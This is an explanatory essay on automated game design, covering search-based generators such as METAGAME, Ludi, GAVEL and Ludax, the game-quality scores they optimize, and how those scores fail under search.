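# What Automated Game Design Learned About Rewarding Interestingness and Depth

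## How a program designs games, and why it needs a score

Automated game design means writing programs that invent games. It is a branch of procedural content generation, the use of software to produce parts of a video game such as terrain, textures or levels, but the program must also produce the rules. Changing what happens when the player touches a ghost in Pac-Man makes a different game, while drawing a new maze does not. Researchers have worked on the problem since the early 1990s, mostly with board games, card games and simple arcade games. Some hope to save designers work. Others want to test a theory of good design by writing it into a program and examining the games it produces, or need unfamiliar games for testing game-playing programs.

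Togelius, Nelson and Liapis, in *Characteristics of Generatable Games*, describe three ways a program can design games. A constructive program assembles each game from parts that its author approved beforehand. A solver-based program takes a list of logical constraints (for example, that the player can win by pushing objects indirectly) and returns games that satisfy them. A search-based program tries one candidate after another and keeps the better ones, so it needs a score for how good each game is, technically called a fitness function or objective function.

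### From written rules to a score

A search-based designer works in a loop. It alters a game's written rules, has other programs play the altered game, computes a score from the record of play, and uses that score to decide whether to keep or discard the altered rules. The next round starts from the rules it kept.

The loop depends on a notation that a program can edit. A game description language is a formal notation for writing the rules of many games so that a computer can run them. *Modern Techniques for Ancient Games* (Browne, 2018) compares two such languages on tic-tac-toe. In the Stanford Logic Group's language, the game takes nearly forty logical statements. Nine statements each declare one cell empty, and another defines a row as the same mark in columns 1, 2 and 3, so enlarging the board means rewriting much of the text. Browne's notation builds games from ludemes, which are named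 units of game-related information such as a type of board or a line of a given length. In this notation, enlarging the board or lengthening the line takes a change to one parameter, and a small random edit is more likely to produce another working game.

Many systems choose their edits by evolutionary search, which *The Quest for Content* (Zamorano, Cetina and Sarro, 2023) lists among the field's standard methods. The program keeps a population of candidate games. Mutation changes one game slightly, for example by turning a 3 into a 4 in the size of the board. Crossover combines two games, for example by taking the board from one and the winning condition from the other. The program scores the offspring, breeds from the high scorers and repeats. Local search, a simpler related method, keeps a single candidate and repeatedly moves to a slightly different one. Both methods select games only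 by their scores.

The score for a whole game nearly always comes from simulated play because, as Togelius and colleagues argue, evaluating a game properly almost certainly requires playing it. A playout is one simulated game, played by programs from start to finish. The simplest programs choose at random among the legal moves. They are fast and need no knowledge of the game. A thousand of their playouts give an estimate, for players who are not trying to win, of how long the game lasts, how often it ends in a draw and how often the first player wins.

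Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds a competent player out of random playouts. To choose a move, the program grows a tree of positions that could follow from the present one. It walks down the tree, at each position taking the move with the highest value of

w/n + c·√(ln N / n),

where n counts how often the program has tried the move, w counts the wins that followed, N counts its visits to the position and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well, the second moves that the program has seldom tried. At the edge of the tree it adds a new position, finishes the game with a random playout and credits the result to every move along the path. After some thousands of repetitions it plays the move it has visited most. More repetitions usually make a stronger player. The method has become the usual choice for unfamiliar games because, as Browne notes, it finds plausible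 moves without any tactical or strategic knowledge, though it plays some games worse than others.

### Three in a row on a 4×4 board

One mutation of tic-tac-toe enlarges the board to 4×4 but keeps the goal at three in a row. This increases the number of possible winning lines from 8 to 24.

The new game looks good when both players move at random. On the ordinary tic-tac-toe board, the first random player wins about 58 per cent of games, the second wins about 29 per cent, and the remaining 13 per cent are draws. Draws should be much rarer on the larger board, because filling its sixteen squares at random with eight marks of each kind completes 4.8 lines on average, against 1.3 for a randomly filled tic-tac-toe board. Nearly every random game produces a winner, and both players win often, the first somewhat more. A score that rewards balance and decisive results in these random games would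 count the mutation as an improvement.

Programs that search ahead show that the enlarged game is broken, because the first player can always win, whereas ordinary tic-tac-toe is always a draw between perfect players. The first player starts by taking one of the four central squares. That square lies on a row, a column and a long diagonal, each four squares long, and the opponent's reply can occupy at most one of these lines. The first player then takes the other central square on a line the opponent hasn't occupied, which makes a pair with an empty square at each end. The opponent can fill only one end, so the first player fills the other and wins with their third mark. A program can find this win by checking all 524,160 sequences of five placements, and MCTS finds it too, given enough samples.

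People fall somewhere in between, at least before they have played. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) described 121 games of this family to participants, gave them an empty board to scribble on and made them think for a minute before answering. For the 4×4 game, the average estimate was a 0.6 chance that the first player wins and a 0.3 chance of a draw, so participants noticed the first player's advantage but didn't realize that the first player can always win. A separate group rated how much fun each game would be, from 0 to 100. This game averaged 59.5, the twentieth-highest rating of the 121 and well above the 51.4 for tic-tac-toe. These ratings are expectations of fun, and someone who had found the open pair would probably rate the game lower.

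Collins and colleagues compared how well several simulated players predicted human estimates of who would win, across all 121 games. Random players accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in those estimates, an MCTS player with 10,000 tree expansions for 60 per cent, and a simulated novice for 81 per cent, which is about as high as the noise in the human answers allows. The novice looks one move ahead, prefers squares that extend its own line, block the opponent's or lie near the centre, and chooses among them with some randomness. It was also nearly 40,000 times faster than MCTS. Browne likewise argues that a superhuman player with unhuman habits could bias the evaluation, and that one slightly better than the average human is more useful. But the novice's success concerns people's first impressions of a game. Stronger players are a better guide to how the game holds up after many plays,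 so a designer who wants to measure both needs to simulate both kinds of player.

### What designers mean by a good game

Balance and length are easy to measure, but board game designers want more from a game. The best-known account of what they want is J. Mark Thompson's essay *Defining the Abstract* (2000), which covers abstract strategy games. These games, such as chess and Go, have little or no luck, no hidden information and no theme that matters to play. Thompson treats each position as a puzzle that one player sets the other, and names four qualities that a game of lasting merit must have.

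- **Depth** means that people can play the game at many different levels of expertise, so that a player goes on learning for a long time. Thompson proposes a measurement. Sort the players into classes such that each class regularly loses to the next; the number of classes is the depth.
- **Clarity** means that an ordinary person can form a judgement about the best move without devoting a career to it. Robert Abbott lost interest in Ultima, a chess variant of his own invention, because he found it opaque.
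- **Drama** means that a player in a weaker position can still recover and win. A rough test is to let a strong player gain an advantage over a weak one and then make them change sides.
- **Decisiveness** means that a player can eventually reach an advantage from which the opponent cannot recover. Critics fault the game Abalone here, because a weaker player who keeps all the pieces in a clump apparently cannot be beaten.

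Clarity conflicts with depth, and drama conflicts with decisiveness. If players know a usable method that always finds the best move, the game is perfectly clear but has no depth. If the player who is behind gets too many chances to recover, the game has drama but never ends. The 4×4 game is extremely clear and decisive but lacks depth and drama, because a player who has seen the open pair has nothing left to learn, and the second player's position is hopeless from the first mark. A score that rewarded only clarity and decisiveness would rate it very highly.

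The game designer Nick Bentley (2013) says Thompson's list is the reason everyone links to the essay, but he disputes the list. It is also hard for a programmer to apply. Measuring depth as Thompson defines it requires the game to have a large following, and a newly generated game has no players. Thompson concedes that drama is even harder to measure, because nobody can easily define "advantage" for an arbitrary game. Researchers have since proposed formal measures of depth that use simulated players of different strengths instead of human players.

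### METAGAME, a generator without a judge

The earliest program known to have generated game rules avoided all of these questions. Barney Pell, then at the University of Cambridge, wanted a fairer test of game-playing programs. Pell (1992) complained in *METAGAME* that programmers had done the interesting analysis of chess themselves and built the results into their programs, so a win showed that the programmer was clever. He proposed a tournament in which programs would receive the rules of new games only after their programmers could no longer help them, and for that he needed a program to generate the games.

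The program works from a grammar, which lists the parts of a chess-like game and the forms each part may take. Pell (1992), in *METAGAME in Symmetric Chess-Like Games*, attached a probability to every choice. For instance, a piece's movement is a leap to a fixed square with probability 0.4, a ride along a line with probability 0.4 and a hop over other pieces with probability 0.2. Other settings control the size of the board and the length of the rules. The program writes every rule from White's point of view and mirrors it for Black, which makes a fair game more likely without a test for fairness. It also runs a light check for absurdities, such as a goal of bringing a piece to a square where it already stands. It does not check whether a player can win the game, a problem that Pell showed to be NP-complete, meaning that no fast general method is known.

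One of METAGAME's games was turncoat-chess, played on a 5×5 board with slugs, termites and fireflies. A player wins by having no legal move at the start of a turn, and termites and fireflies change sides when they reach the far rank. Pell studied the rules for twenty minutes, found a plan for winning and two ways to counter it, and concluded that the game could prove interesting. This is thin evidence, because Pell had not yet played it against anyone. *Computational Game Creativity*, by Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius, attributes whatever quality METAGAME's games had to chess itself and to the human-written specifications for changing its rules.

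Pell knew that the generator might produce dull games but thought this mattered little, since programs don't get bored. Pell added that if a program could identify a game as uninteresting, "this would seem to be a true sign of intelligence", and the field would have matured. In *Evolutionary Game Design*, Browne says that Ludi, the system that evolved the published board game Yavalath in 2007, met that challenge.

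### The score as a proxy

No program can directly compute how interesting a game is, because interest develops in players over many games and varies between people and cultures. Every search-based system therefore optimizes a measurable proxy, such as the share of drawn games or how quickly a program learns to play, in place of the quality its author cares about.

A good proxy can still fail under search. Collins and colleagues predicted their participants' fun ratings from three measures computed from the simulated novice's playouts: how balanced and decisive the results were, how long the game lasted (moderate lengths were best), and how often the novice beat a random player. Across 121 games, these measures together accounted for 57 per cent of the variation in average ratings, close to the maximum of about 60 per cent that noise in the ratings allowed. But the researchers had written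 those games by hand, without using search to raise their scores.

A search program that can write any rules could produce the following game. Ten cards lie face up, one worth a point and the rest worth nothing. On each turn a player picks a card, adds its value to their total and puts it back. After ten turns each, the player with the higher total wins, and a coin toss settles ties. Two thinking players split the wins evenly and never draw. The program can set the number of turns to whatever scores best. A player who looks one move ahead beats a random player almost every time. The game therefore earns close to full marks on all three measures, even though nobody would want to play it twice.

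This is an example of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tend to collapse once an authority uses them for control. The law is commonly shortened to the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. When the target is a score for games, this happens through two mechanisms.

The milder problem is that selecting games by score also selects for measurement error. The score S is the sum of a game's quality Q and the error E in measuring it, so a program that keeps the highest S out of many thousand candidates favors both high quality and lucky error. If Q and E are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_Q and σ_E, each extra point of S brings on average only σ_Q²/(σ_Q² + σ_E²) points of Q. Quality still rises with the score, but more slowly. If the standard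 deviations are equal, half of the apparent gain is error on average.

The card game shows the more damaging mechanism. It lies outside the range of games on which anyone had checked the formula, and there the score no longer tracks quality at all. Nothing keeps a search inside that range, and if the highest scores lie outside it, a more powerful search will reach them sooner. Researchers call this gaming a proxy, meaning that the score rises but the quality it stands for does not. The term doesn't imply intent, since mutation and selection produce this result without any model of what the author wanted.

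Some of a game's flaws are much easier to measure than its merits. Browne considers it a reliable sign of a flawed game if play runs too long or ends very quickly, if the game is unfair, or if it is often drawn, and says these are easy to measure through self-play. But he thinks no indicator of quality is universal.

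## Ruling out broken games

Browne's tests for game length, fairness and drawn games come from two earlier works, his own 2009 doctoral thesis and *Computer-Aided Game Inventing*, a 2003 report by Ingo Althöfer, a mathematician at the University of Jena. Althöfer wrote about how computers could help human inventors, and the Chessprogramming wiki's *Ingo Althöfer* page also lists a 2002 workshop paper on inventing game variants with a computer's help. After changing a rule, a person may need weeks of play to discover that the first player nearly always wins, but a program can play the new version hundreds of times overnight and count the results.

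### Three tests on one game

*Measuring Games* (Browne, 2022) applies the tests to Mu Torere, an eighteenth-century Māori game. Eight points form a ring around a ninth in the centre. Each player starts with four pieces side by side on the ring, leaving the centre empty. A player moves one piece to the adjacent empty point, and a player who cannot move loses. Browne compares four versions of the rule for moving and finds a flaw in three of them.

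- **Any piece may move.** The first player moves an inner piece to the centre. The point it leaves now has only the first player's pieces around it, so the opponent cannot move and loses at once. The game is too short.
- **On each player's first turn, the piece must stand next to an enemy piece.** This rules out the immediate win. After the opening move, however, each player has only one legal move, and the second player can then spring the same trap. The game is unfair.
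- **The restriction applies on every turn.** The piece that moves always leaves an enemy piece with somewhere to go, so nobody ever runs out of moves. The game is indecisive.
- **The restriction applies on the first two turns.** This version passes all three tests.

Random play is enough to show that the first version is broken, because two of the first player's four legal moves win immediately. Browne recommends random playouts for this filtering because they reach a wide range of positions, but he adds that they provide little information about a game's quality.

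The right limits depend on the kind of game. *Procedural Content Generation for GDL Descriptions of Simplified Boardgames* (2015) describes a generator of chess-like games whose score allows many draws between equally strong players but favors games in which a stronger player beats a weaker one easily and quickly. Its length score rises until the average game fills half of the permitted turns and then stays at the maximum, so it penalizes short games but not long ones. *Generation and Evaluation in the Human Invention Process through the Lens of Game Design* (2025) measures fairness and draws together, as the distance between the observed results and an ideal in which each player wins half the games and nobody draws. The results come from 200 playouts by the simulated novice that Collins and colleagues developed.

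### A balanced game that wasn't

Hom and Marks (2007), in *Automatic Design of Balanced Board Games*, turned fairness and draws into a score and let a search raise it. They built games from parts of tic-tac-toe, Reversi and checkers: eight board sizes, three kinds of piece and six ways to win, which combine into 144 games. Allowing up to two unusual rules per game, such as the right to take back an opponent's move once, brought the total to 5,616. Zillions of Games, a commercial program that plays any board game written in its notation, played each candidate against itself 100 times, with one second per move. If the first player won A games, the second player won B, and D ended in draws, the balance score was

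100 − |A − B| − D.

A game could earn up to 11 more points for differing from its nearest neighbour in the population.

The search started from 32 traditional games and close variants. Each new game took its board from one parent, its pieces from another and its winning condition from a third. It replaced the lowest-scoring game if it scored higher. After 500 rounds and several hundred hours of computing, the top five games averaged 85.4 points, compared with 69.8 for the best five starting games and 65.4 for the best five of 500 random combinations.

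The winning game was three in a row on a 5×5 board, where each player may take back one of the opponent's moves once per game. The first player won 47 games, the second won 50, and three were draws, for a balance of 94. But the game shares a flaw with three in a row on the 4×4 board, since the first player can win in fewer than five moves. The engine could not find the win in one second. When Hom and Marks gave it three seconds, the first player won most of the games, and they call the high score undeserved.

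The search had found a game that the engine played badly, and the score could not distinguish it from a fair one. Ordinary 8×8 checkers scored only 48 for balance, mainly because the engine drew 45 of its 100 games.

Hom and Marks wanted the engine to keep searching until the position had settled, but they had no access to its source code. A longer time limit would have exposed the flaw in this game, but any fixed limit will miss other games whose winning plan takes slightly too long to find, and a search for high scores will favour those games. Browne preferred players of modest strength, who can expose flaws as obvious as those in Mu Torere but not this one.

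One precaution is to test a game at two playing strengths, set by thinking time, and distrust it if its balance differs between them. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) reports such tests for chess variants. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program trained by playing against itself, played 10,000 games of each variant at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute per move. Because it tends to repeat moves, the researchers added randomness to the first 20 moves of each game. That much play is practical for a handful of variants that people have already chosen, but not for thousands of candidates.

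### GAVEL's sequence of tests

*GAVEL* (Todd, Piette and colleagues, 2024) searches a much larger space of rules, so it arranges its tests to spend little time on bad games. It uses a language model to mutate games written in Ludii, the notation of ludemes that Browne helped to develop.

Todd and colleagues began with 1,182 games in Ludii. They removed puzzles, mancala games and games with long descriptions, set 14 games aside as starting points for the search, and kept 574 for training. From each training game they cut every expression in brackets, such as the one that sets the size of the board, which gave nearly 50,000 examples. They trained CodeLlama-13b, an openly available model for writing code, to fill each gap from the text on either side. To mutate a game, GAVEL deletes one bracketed expression and has the model write a replacement.

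A model trained to restore missing text may put back exactly what was there. In a test of 300 mutations at the settings GAVEL uses, only 18 per cent of the mutations of training games were both new and grammatical, compared with 43 per cent for the 14 games the model had never seen. The search therefore starts from those 14.

Each new game then goes through the following tests:

1. If the rules do not compile, the game scores −3.
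2. If they compile but nobody can play the game, for instance because it puts no pieces on the board, it scores −2.
3. Random players complete 100 playouts. If the players' win rates differ by more than 0.5, or if fewer than half of the positions offer a choice of moves, the game scores −1.
4. MCTS players with a quarter of a second per move play ten games against each other and ten against a random player. Six measures taken from these games produce a score between 0.01 and 1.

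Other systems had also run quick tests first. Ludi, the program behind Yavalath, checked that a game was viable before assessing it further. *Automatic Game Design* (Togelius, 2008) describes an arcade-game generator that gave a negative score to any game a random player could win. Only the remaining games went on to the slower part of the evaluation.

GAVEL's six measures all run from 0 to 1:

| Measure | What it counts |
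|---|---|
| Balance | One minus the gap between the players' win rates |
| Decisiveness | Share of playouts that do not end in a draw |
| Completion | Share of playouts that reach an end under the game's own rules |
| Agency | Share of turns on which the player has more than one legal move |
| Coverage | Share of the board's spaces that a piece occupies at some point |
| Strategic depth | Share of games that the MCTS player wins against the random player |

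Passing the strategic depth measure is weak evidence that a game is deep, because a game can pass with only a little room for skill.

### Why the worst measure counts most

GAVEL combines the measures with a harmonic mean, which divides their number by the sum of their reciprocals:

H = 6 / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂ + … + 1/m₆).

Suppose a game scores 0.9 on five measures and 0.1 on the sixth. The ordinary average is (5 × 0.9 + 0.1)/6, or about 0.77, which looks respectable. The harmonic mean is 6/(5/0.9 + 1/0.1), or about 0.39. The effect of a small improvement on the harmonic mean varies with the inverse square of the measure, so improving the measure at 0.1 raises it 81 times as much as an equal improvement in one at 0.9. The search therefore gains most by repairing a game's worst flaw.

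Three in a row on the 4×4 board shows how the harmonic mean differs from the ordinary average. Suppose the MCTS player who moves first finds the win every time. Balance is then 0, which GAVEL raises to 0.01 so that the formula still works. Each game ends after five marks, so coverage is 5/16, or about 0.31, and the other four measures are at or near 1. The ordinary average is about 0.72, while the harmonic mean is less than 0.06.

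The protection is weaker against flaws that are serious but not total. If the first player wins nine games out of ten, balance is 0.2, and a game that is perfect on the other five measures still scores 0.6. Todd and colleagues treat a score above 0.5 as a sign that a game may be worthwhile. A game can reach 0.5 with any one measure as low as one seventh if the other five are perfect.

Ten playouts also give a noisy estimate of balance. A fair game without draws would score about 0.75 on average, because ten coin tosses seldom split five and five. If the first player wins a game 70 per cent of the time, its ten playouts would still split evenly about one time in ten, giving it a perfect balance score. GAVEL keeps a game until a higher-scoring one replaces it, so games with lucky scores tend to accumulate.

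### Keeping variety apart from quality

A search that keeps only the highest-scoring games tends to end up with many versions of one game. Hom and Marks tried to prevent this by adding points for difference to the score. But a dull game can then make up for being dull by being unusual, and someone has to decide how much an unusual rule should count relative to balance. Quality-diversity search avoids this trade-off by keeping the best game of each of many kinds.

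GAVEL uses a method of this type called MAP-Elites, which divides an archive into cells by the characteristics of the games and stores at most one game in each. A new game enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the game already there. A connection game doesn't have to outscore a game of capture, because the two belong in different cells. A mediocre game can also stay in the archive and produce better descendants, until a better game of its own kind replaces it.

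Deciding what counts as a kind of game is difficult. Ludii describes each game by 510 features, most of them yes-or-no facts such as whether the two sides have different rules. Todd and colleagues reduced these features to two numbers using principal component analysis, a standard method that summarizes many correlated features in a few numbers. They then divided the range of each number into 40 intervals, which gives a grid of 1,600 cells.

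Two numbers retain only about 28 per cent of the variation in the features, so very different games can fall into the same cell. On a grid of about this size, the 574 training games occupied only 215 cells. An archive that kept one game per cell would have discarded more than 60 per cent of them, however good they were. Adding a third dimension while keeping roughly the same number of cells left fewer intervals on each scale, and the games occupied only 101 cells.

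### What the search found

Todd and colleagues did three runs of GAVEL, each starting from the 14 reserved games, which included Hex, Reversi, Gomoku and Yavalath, and lasting 500 steps. At each step GAVEL picked three games from the archive and made three mutations of each, or 4,500 mutations per run. A run took about 48 hours.

Todd and colleagues compared GAVEL with two ways of producing 4,500 games without a search. In plain sampling, the same trained model repeatedly mutated the 14 original games and never built on its own successes. The other method gave OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o the 14 games as examples and instructed it to modify one. They also tried a variant of GAVEL that learned from past successes which part of the rules to change. "New cells" in the table are those that no game in the Ludii collection occupies. The figures are averages over three runs.

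| Method | Quality-diversity score | Cells with a game above 0 | Cells with a game above 0.5 | New cells above 0 | New cells above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 395.6 | 117.7 | 106.7 | 26.7 | 21.7 |
| GAVEL, learned choice of edits | 341.2 | 96.7 | 88.3 | 19.7 | 16.0 |
| Plain sampling | 296.9 | 89.0 | 83.0 | 14.7 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 268.2 | 84.7 | 80.7 | 16.7 | 15.3 |

GAVEL filled significantly more cells with high-scoring games than plain sampling or GPT-4o did. Its lead in new cells was not statistically significant, with only three runs. Much of the success came from the language model, since plain sampling filled 78 per cent as many high-scoring cells as the full search.

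The quality-diversity score is the sum of the scores of all the games in the archive, with 2 added to each so that the total never falls when a poor game enters. A barely acceptable game in an empty cell adds more than 2 points, while improving an existing game from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only 0.4. The total therefore mostly reflects how many cells the search has filled. The threshold of 0.5 adds little information about quality, since about nine in ten of the games that passed the first three tests exceeded it.

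All of these figures use the score that GAVEL was trying to raise, so they cannot show whether anyone would enjoy the games. For that, Todd and colleagues asked experts who knew the Ludii collection to try some of the promising high scorers. They present three:

- **YavaGo** descends from Yavalath. Players place pieces on a hexagonal board, and five in a row wins but four in a row loses, so a player must complete the five by joining shorter rows. A player also removes enemy pieces by surrounding them, as in Go. In one game between MCTS players, Black captured the piece that blocked a winning row and created a second threat with the same move.
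- **Havabu** is a version of Havannah on an 8×8 square board. A player wins by connecting three sides or two corners, and may not place a piece next to the one the opponent has just placed.
- **HopThrough** changes Breakthrough, a race to the far side of the board. Pieces move only by hopping over other pieces and never capture.

YavaGo is the most persuasive of the three because its two sources affect each other. A capture can break up a defence against five in a row. But the experts tried games that had already scored well, and Todd and colleagues do not report how many the experts rejected. The experts' choice shows that some high-scoring games are interesting, but not how many are, or whether any low-scoring games are interesting too.

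### Good games that fail, and dull games that pass

Some of GAVEL's tests penalize features that are not flaws. GAVEL stops a playout after 50 moves by each player and records a draw. Todd and colleagues accept that this excludes many potentially interesting games, including some that stronger players would finish within the limit, but longer playouts would have made the search require too much computation. A playout that reaches the limit counts against a game twice, once as a draw and once as incomplete. If eight out of ten playouts reach it, the game cannot score above 0.43. Full-size Go would score poorly because it usually takes far more than 50 moves a side.

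Coverage is harder to justify, because some good games leave most of the board empty. Halim, Baig and Zafar (2014) had also measured use of the playing area, and an untouched corner of the board may well be a sign of poor design. But Gomoku, one of GAVEL's starting games, is won by getting five in a row on a large board. On a 15×15 board, a game that ends after 30 stones has a coverage of 30/225, or 0.13, which limits its score to 0.48 even if everything else is perfect. A mutation that shrinks the board could raise the score without making the game any better.

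The tests also don't detect dullness. The card game in which players keep picking the only card worth a point would score well on balance, decisiveness, completion, agency and the contest with a random player. GAVEL also produced games with equipment that no rule used, such as dice that nobody rolls, and none of the six measures detects this. Todd and colleagues call their measures minimal criteria and say that meeting them is far from sufficient evidence that a game is interesting.

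In *Ludax*, Todd, Padula and colleagues (2025) later applied similar tests to games from other generators. They introduced a notation for board games whose simulations run on graphics processors, about 3 to 450 times as fast as Ludii's depending on the game, so they could run 100 playouts per game instead of 10. They replaced the random opponent in the depth measure with an MCTS player that samples half as many continuations as its rival. They called a game potentially interesting if its combined score exceeded 0.4.

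They tested 100 games assembled at random from the notation's grammar and 100 from each of two language models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Meta's Llama 4. The models had no special training in Ludax. Each was given the grammar, ten known games as examples, and a nonsensical name for the new game, such as "Outstanding Rainbow Spaniel", to encourage variety. The last two columns give medians for the playable games only.

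| Source of games | Playable | Potentially interesting | Combined score | Strategic depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten known games | 100% | 100% | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Random assembly | 4% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95% | 83% | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 | 82% | 42% | 0.49 | 0.68 |

The tests separate random rules from coherent ones very well, but they are much less informative about coherent games. Tic-tac-toe, one of the ten known games, passed as potentially interesting. Llama 4's playable games had a higher median depth than the known games, which include Hex, Reversi and checkers, even though fewer than half of Llama 4's games passed overall. Todd and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and warn that their MCTS players, with only 100 samples per move, often miss good moves. They did not measure variety, so a model could have scored well by slightly altering the examples it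 was given.

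## Fitting many aesthetic measures to players' rankings

Years before GAVEL, Browne tried to go beyond filtering and predict which working games people would enjoy. He did this in 2007 with Ludi, the subject of his doctoral thesis. He measured dozens of qualities in games, asked people which games they preferred, and built a score from the measures that best matched their answers, rather than deciding in advance which qualities make a good game.

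The idea came from Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Browne was working as a programmer when he wrote a book about Hex and then another about its hundreds of relatives. In an interview with the game reviewer James Nathan, *Brief interview with Dr Cameron Browne* (Nathan, 2018), he recalled noticing that many of these games combined the same few rules in different ways on different boards, which a computer could also do. Ludi made a new game in milliseconds but took several minutes to hours to measure its quality, and most of the thesis was about how to measure it.

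### Fifty-seven measures

Ludi stores a game as a tree of rules, with branches for the players, the board, the movement of pieces and the ways to win or lose. Its language has more than 200 keywords and covers turn-based two-player games without luck or hidden information. Browne had to program each keyword himself. While collecting games to start the search, he found that most of those he wanted to add needed new keywords, which he took as a bad sign in a supposedly general system.

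Ludi plays games using a simple program. Small routines called advisors each score one aspect of a position, and a policy sets the weight of each advisor for a given game. The program uses the weighted scores both to choose moves and to estimate who is ahead.

The 57 measures fall into three groups. Sixteen describe the rules, for example whether a player wins by making a row of pieces. Eleven describe the results of self-play, such as the share of draws and the advantage of moving first. The other thirty describe how the games unfold. *Rules and mechanics*, a textbook chapter that Browne wrote with Nelson, Togelius and others, explains that for these Ludi relies on the lead history, a record of how far the eventual winner was ahead or behind at each turn.

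### A lead history worked through

Four of the measures can be written in simple forms that keep Browne's ideas, if not every detail of his formulas. Suppose Ludi plays G games, and game g lasts M_g moves. Two of the measures need only the results:

completion = (number of games that produce a winner) / G

duration = average over all games of |M_g − M*| / M*

M* is the length that players are assumed to prefer. Completion should be high. Duration measures how far game lengths are from M*, so it should be close to 0.

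The other two need the lead history. Let W_n be the estimated strength of the eventual winner's position after move n, and V_n that of the eventual loser's, with the difference scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The lead is then

L_n = W_n − V_n.

Drama is the eventual winner's average deficit over the moves at which they were behind, or 0 if they were never behind. Late uncertainty is 1 minus the average of |L_n| over the second half of the game, excluding the final move, which settles the result. It is high when neither side leads by much until near the end.

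Here are two invented games, both of which end with a win on move 10.

| Move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in the first game | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Lead in the second game | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

In the first game, the eventual winner is behind from move 2 to move 6. The deficits add up to 1.2 over five moves, so drama is 0.24. On moves 6 to 9, the average distance from a level position is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0 + 0.3)/4, or 0.15, which makes late uncertainty 0.85. The second game has no drama, and its late uncertainty is only 0.25. The two games score the same on completion and duration, because both produce a winner after ten moves.

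These measures are weak because they depend on an estimate of who is ahead. A lead history needs a general definition of advantage at every move, which Thompson thought was very hard to give. In three in a row on the 4×4 board, advisors that overlooked the open pair would rate the game as close until the last moment, giving it a high score for uncertainty. Advisors that misjudge a position can also record a dramatic comeback by a player who was winning all along. A search that rewards drama and uncertainty may therefore favour games that its own players evaluate badly.

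### What 628 comparisons can support

To find out which measures mattered, Browne had 57 people compare 79 games. Each participant played two games, said which was better, and then moved on to another pair, for a total of 628 comparisons, or about 11 per person. Ludi also played the same games against itself and recorded all 57 measures.

Asking people which of two games they prefer avoids the problem that one person's seven out of ten is another person's nine, but it spreads the evidence thinly. Seventy-nine games make 3,081 possible pairs, so the survey covered at most about a fifth of them directly, and the rest of the ranking has to come from chains of preferences. Each game appeared in only about 16 comparisons, so a game that people prefer 60 per cent of the time would still have more than a one-in-four chance of winning half or fewer.

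Browne then narrowed the 57 measures to the 17 that best predicted the ranking. A review of the thesis, *Cameron Browne’s “Automatic generation and evaluation of recombination games”* (Nathan, 2018), lists duration, late uncertainty, killer moves, permanence and the variation in a game's clarity among the 17. Coolness, which measures how often players must make moves that harm their own position, was not included. Nathan had expected to like games with a lot of it.

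The published accounts disagree about the measures taken from the rules. According to Nathan, some of the 17 concerned the victory condition, such as whether the goal is to group one's pieces. Nelson and colleagues write that no measure of this type ultimately proved useful when compared with the players' rankings. The difference matters because a score that gives credit for a particular goal rewards a genre, regardless of how well each game plays.

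With 57 adjustable weights and only 79 games, a formula can match a ranking without containing any information about quality. If all 57 measures were random numbers, their best weighted sum would still account for 57/78 of the variation in the ranking on average, or 73 per cent. Seventeen random measures chosen in advance would account for 17/78, or 22 per cent. But if someone checks all 57 against the ranking and keeps the 17 that fit best, the figure rises to well over half, at least when the measures are unrelated to one another.

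A close fit to the original 79 games is therefore weak evidence that the score would work on other games. Sorenson and Pasquier raised this doubt about Ludi in *The evolution of fun* (2010), a paper on generating video game levels. They described Ludi's score as a weighted sum of 57 criteria gathered from psychology, subjective aesthetics and correspondence with game designers, and questioned whether a model with so many parts would generalize. Cutting the 57 measures to 17 answers only part of their objection, because the 17 were chosen using the same 79 games.

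One standard safeguard is leave-one-out cross-validation. The researcher sets one game aside, fits the formula to the other 78, predicts how people would rate the missing game, and repeats this for every game. For the test to be valid, the missing game must also be excluded when choosing the measures. *Determining Game Quality Through UCT Tree Shape Analysis* (Williams, 2010), a master's thesis inspired by Browne's work, used this method because there was no time to program enough games for a separate test set. The thesis tested whether the shape of the search tree that MCTS builds could predict a game's quality. A tree grows thin and deep when each position offers only one good move, and broad when all the moves look equally promising. One combination of tree statistics and learning method did extremely well at telling playable games from unplayable ones, which is easier than predicting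 quality.

A sterner test is to predict people's opinions of games that did not exist when the formula was fitted. Ludi's search supplied those games.

### Keeping the failures

Browne ran the search in the month before his thesis was due. It ran for two weeks on three ordinary desktop computers, two in his house in London and one in the Brisbane office of his supervisor, Frederic Maire. Each computer had its own population, and all three populations started from the 79 games in the survey.

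At each step Ludi chose two fairly high-scoring parents, combined their rule trees and mutated the child. Most children broke the grammar of the language, and Ludi discarded them. Browne didn't count these discarded games but told Nathan that there must have been millions. Ludi also threw out games that ran too slowly, ended mostly in draws or too closely resembled a game already in the population. It named each remaining game using letter patterns from a list of Tolkien-style names, and then measured the game.

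This left 1,389 new games. A playability filter then rejected any game that ended in a draw more than half the time, favoured one player, gave a serious advantage to moving first or second, or was too short or too long on average. Only 19 games (about 1.4 per cent) passed.

Ludi kept the other 1,370 in the population with low scores, and they could still become parents. Yavalath, the best known of the 19, inherited its rules from games with serious flaws, so it would not have evolved if Ludi had removed every game that failed the filter.

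A poor game can be one small change away from a good one, but no one can tell from a score for the whole game that part of it is worth keeping. In a game where a player wins with either four in a row or three in a row, the first goal is almost useless, because a player will nearly always complete a three before a four, and the game is probably over too quickly. If three in a row loses instead, the result is Yavalath's rule.

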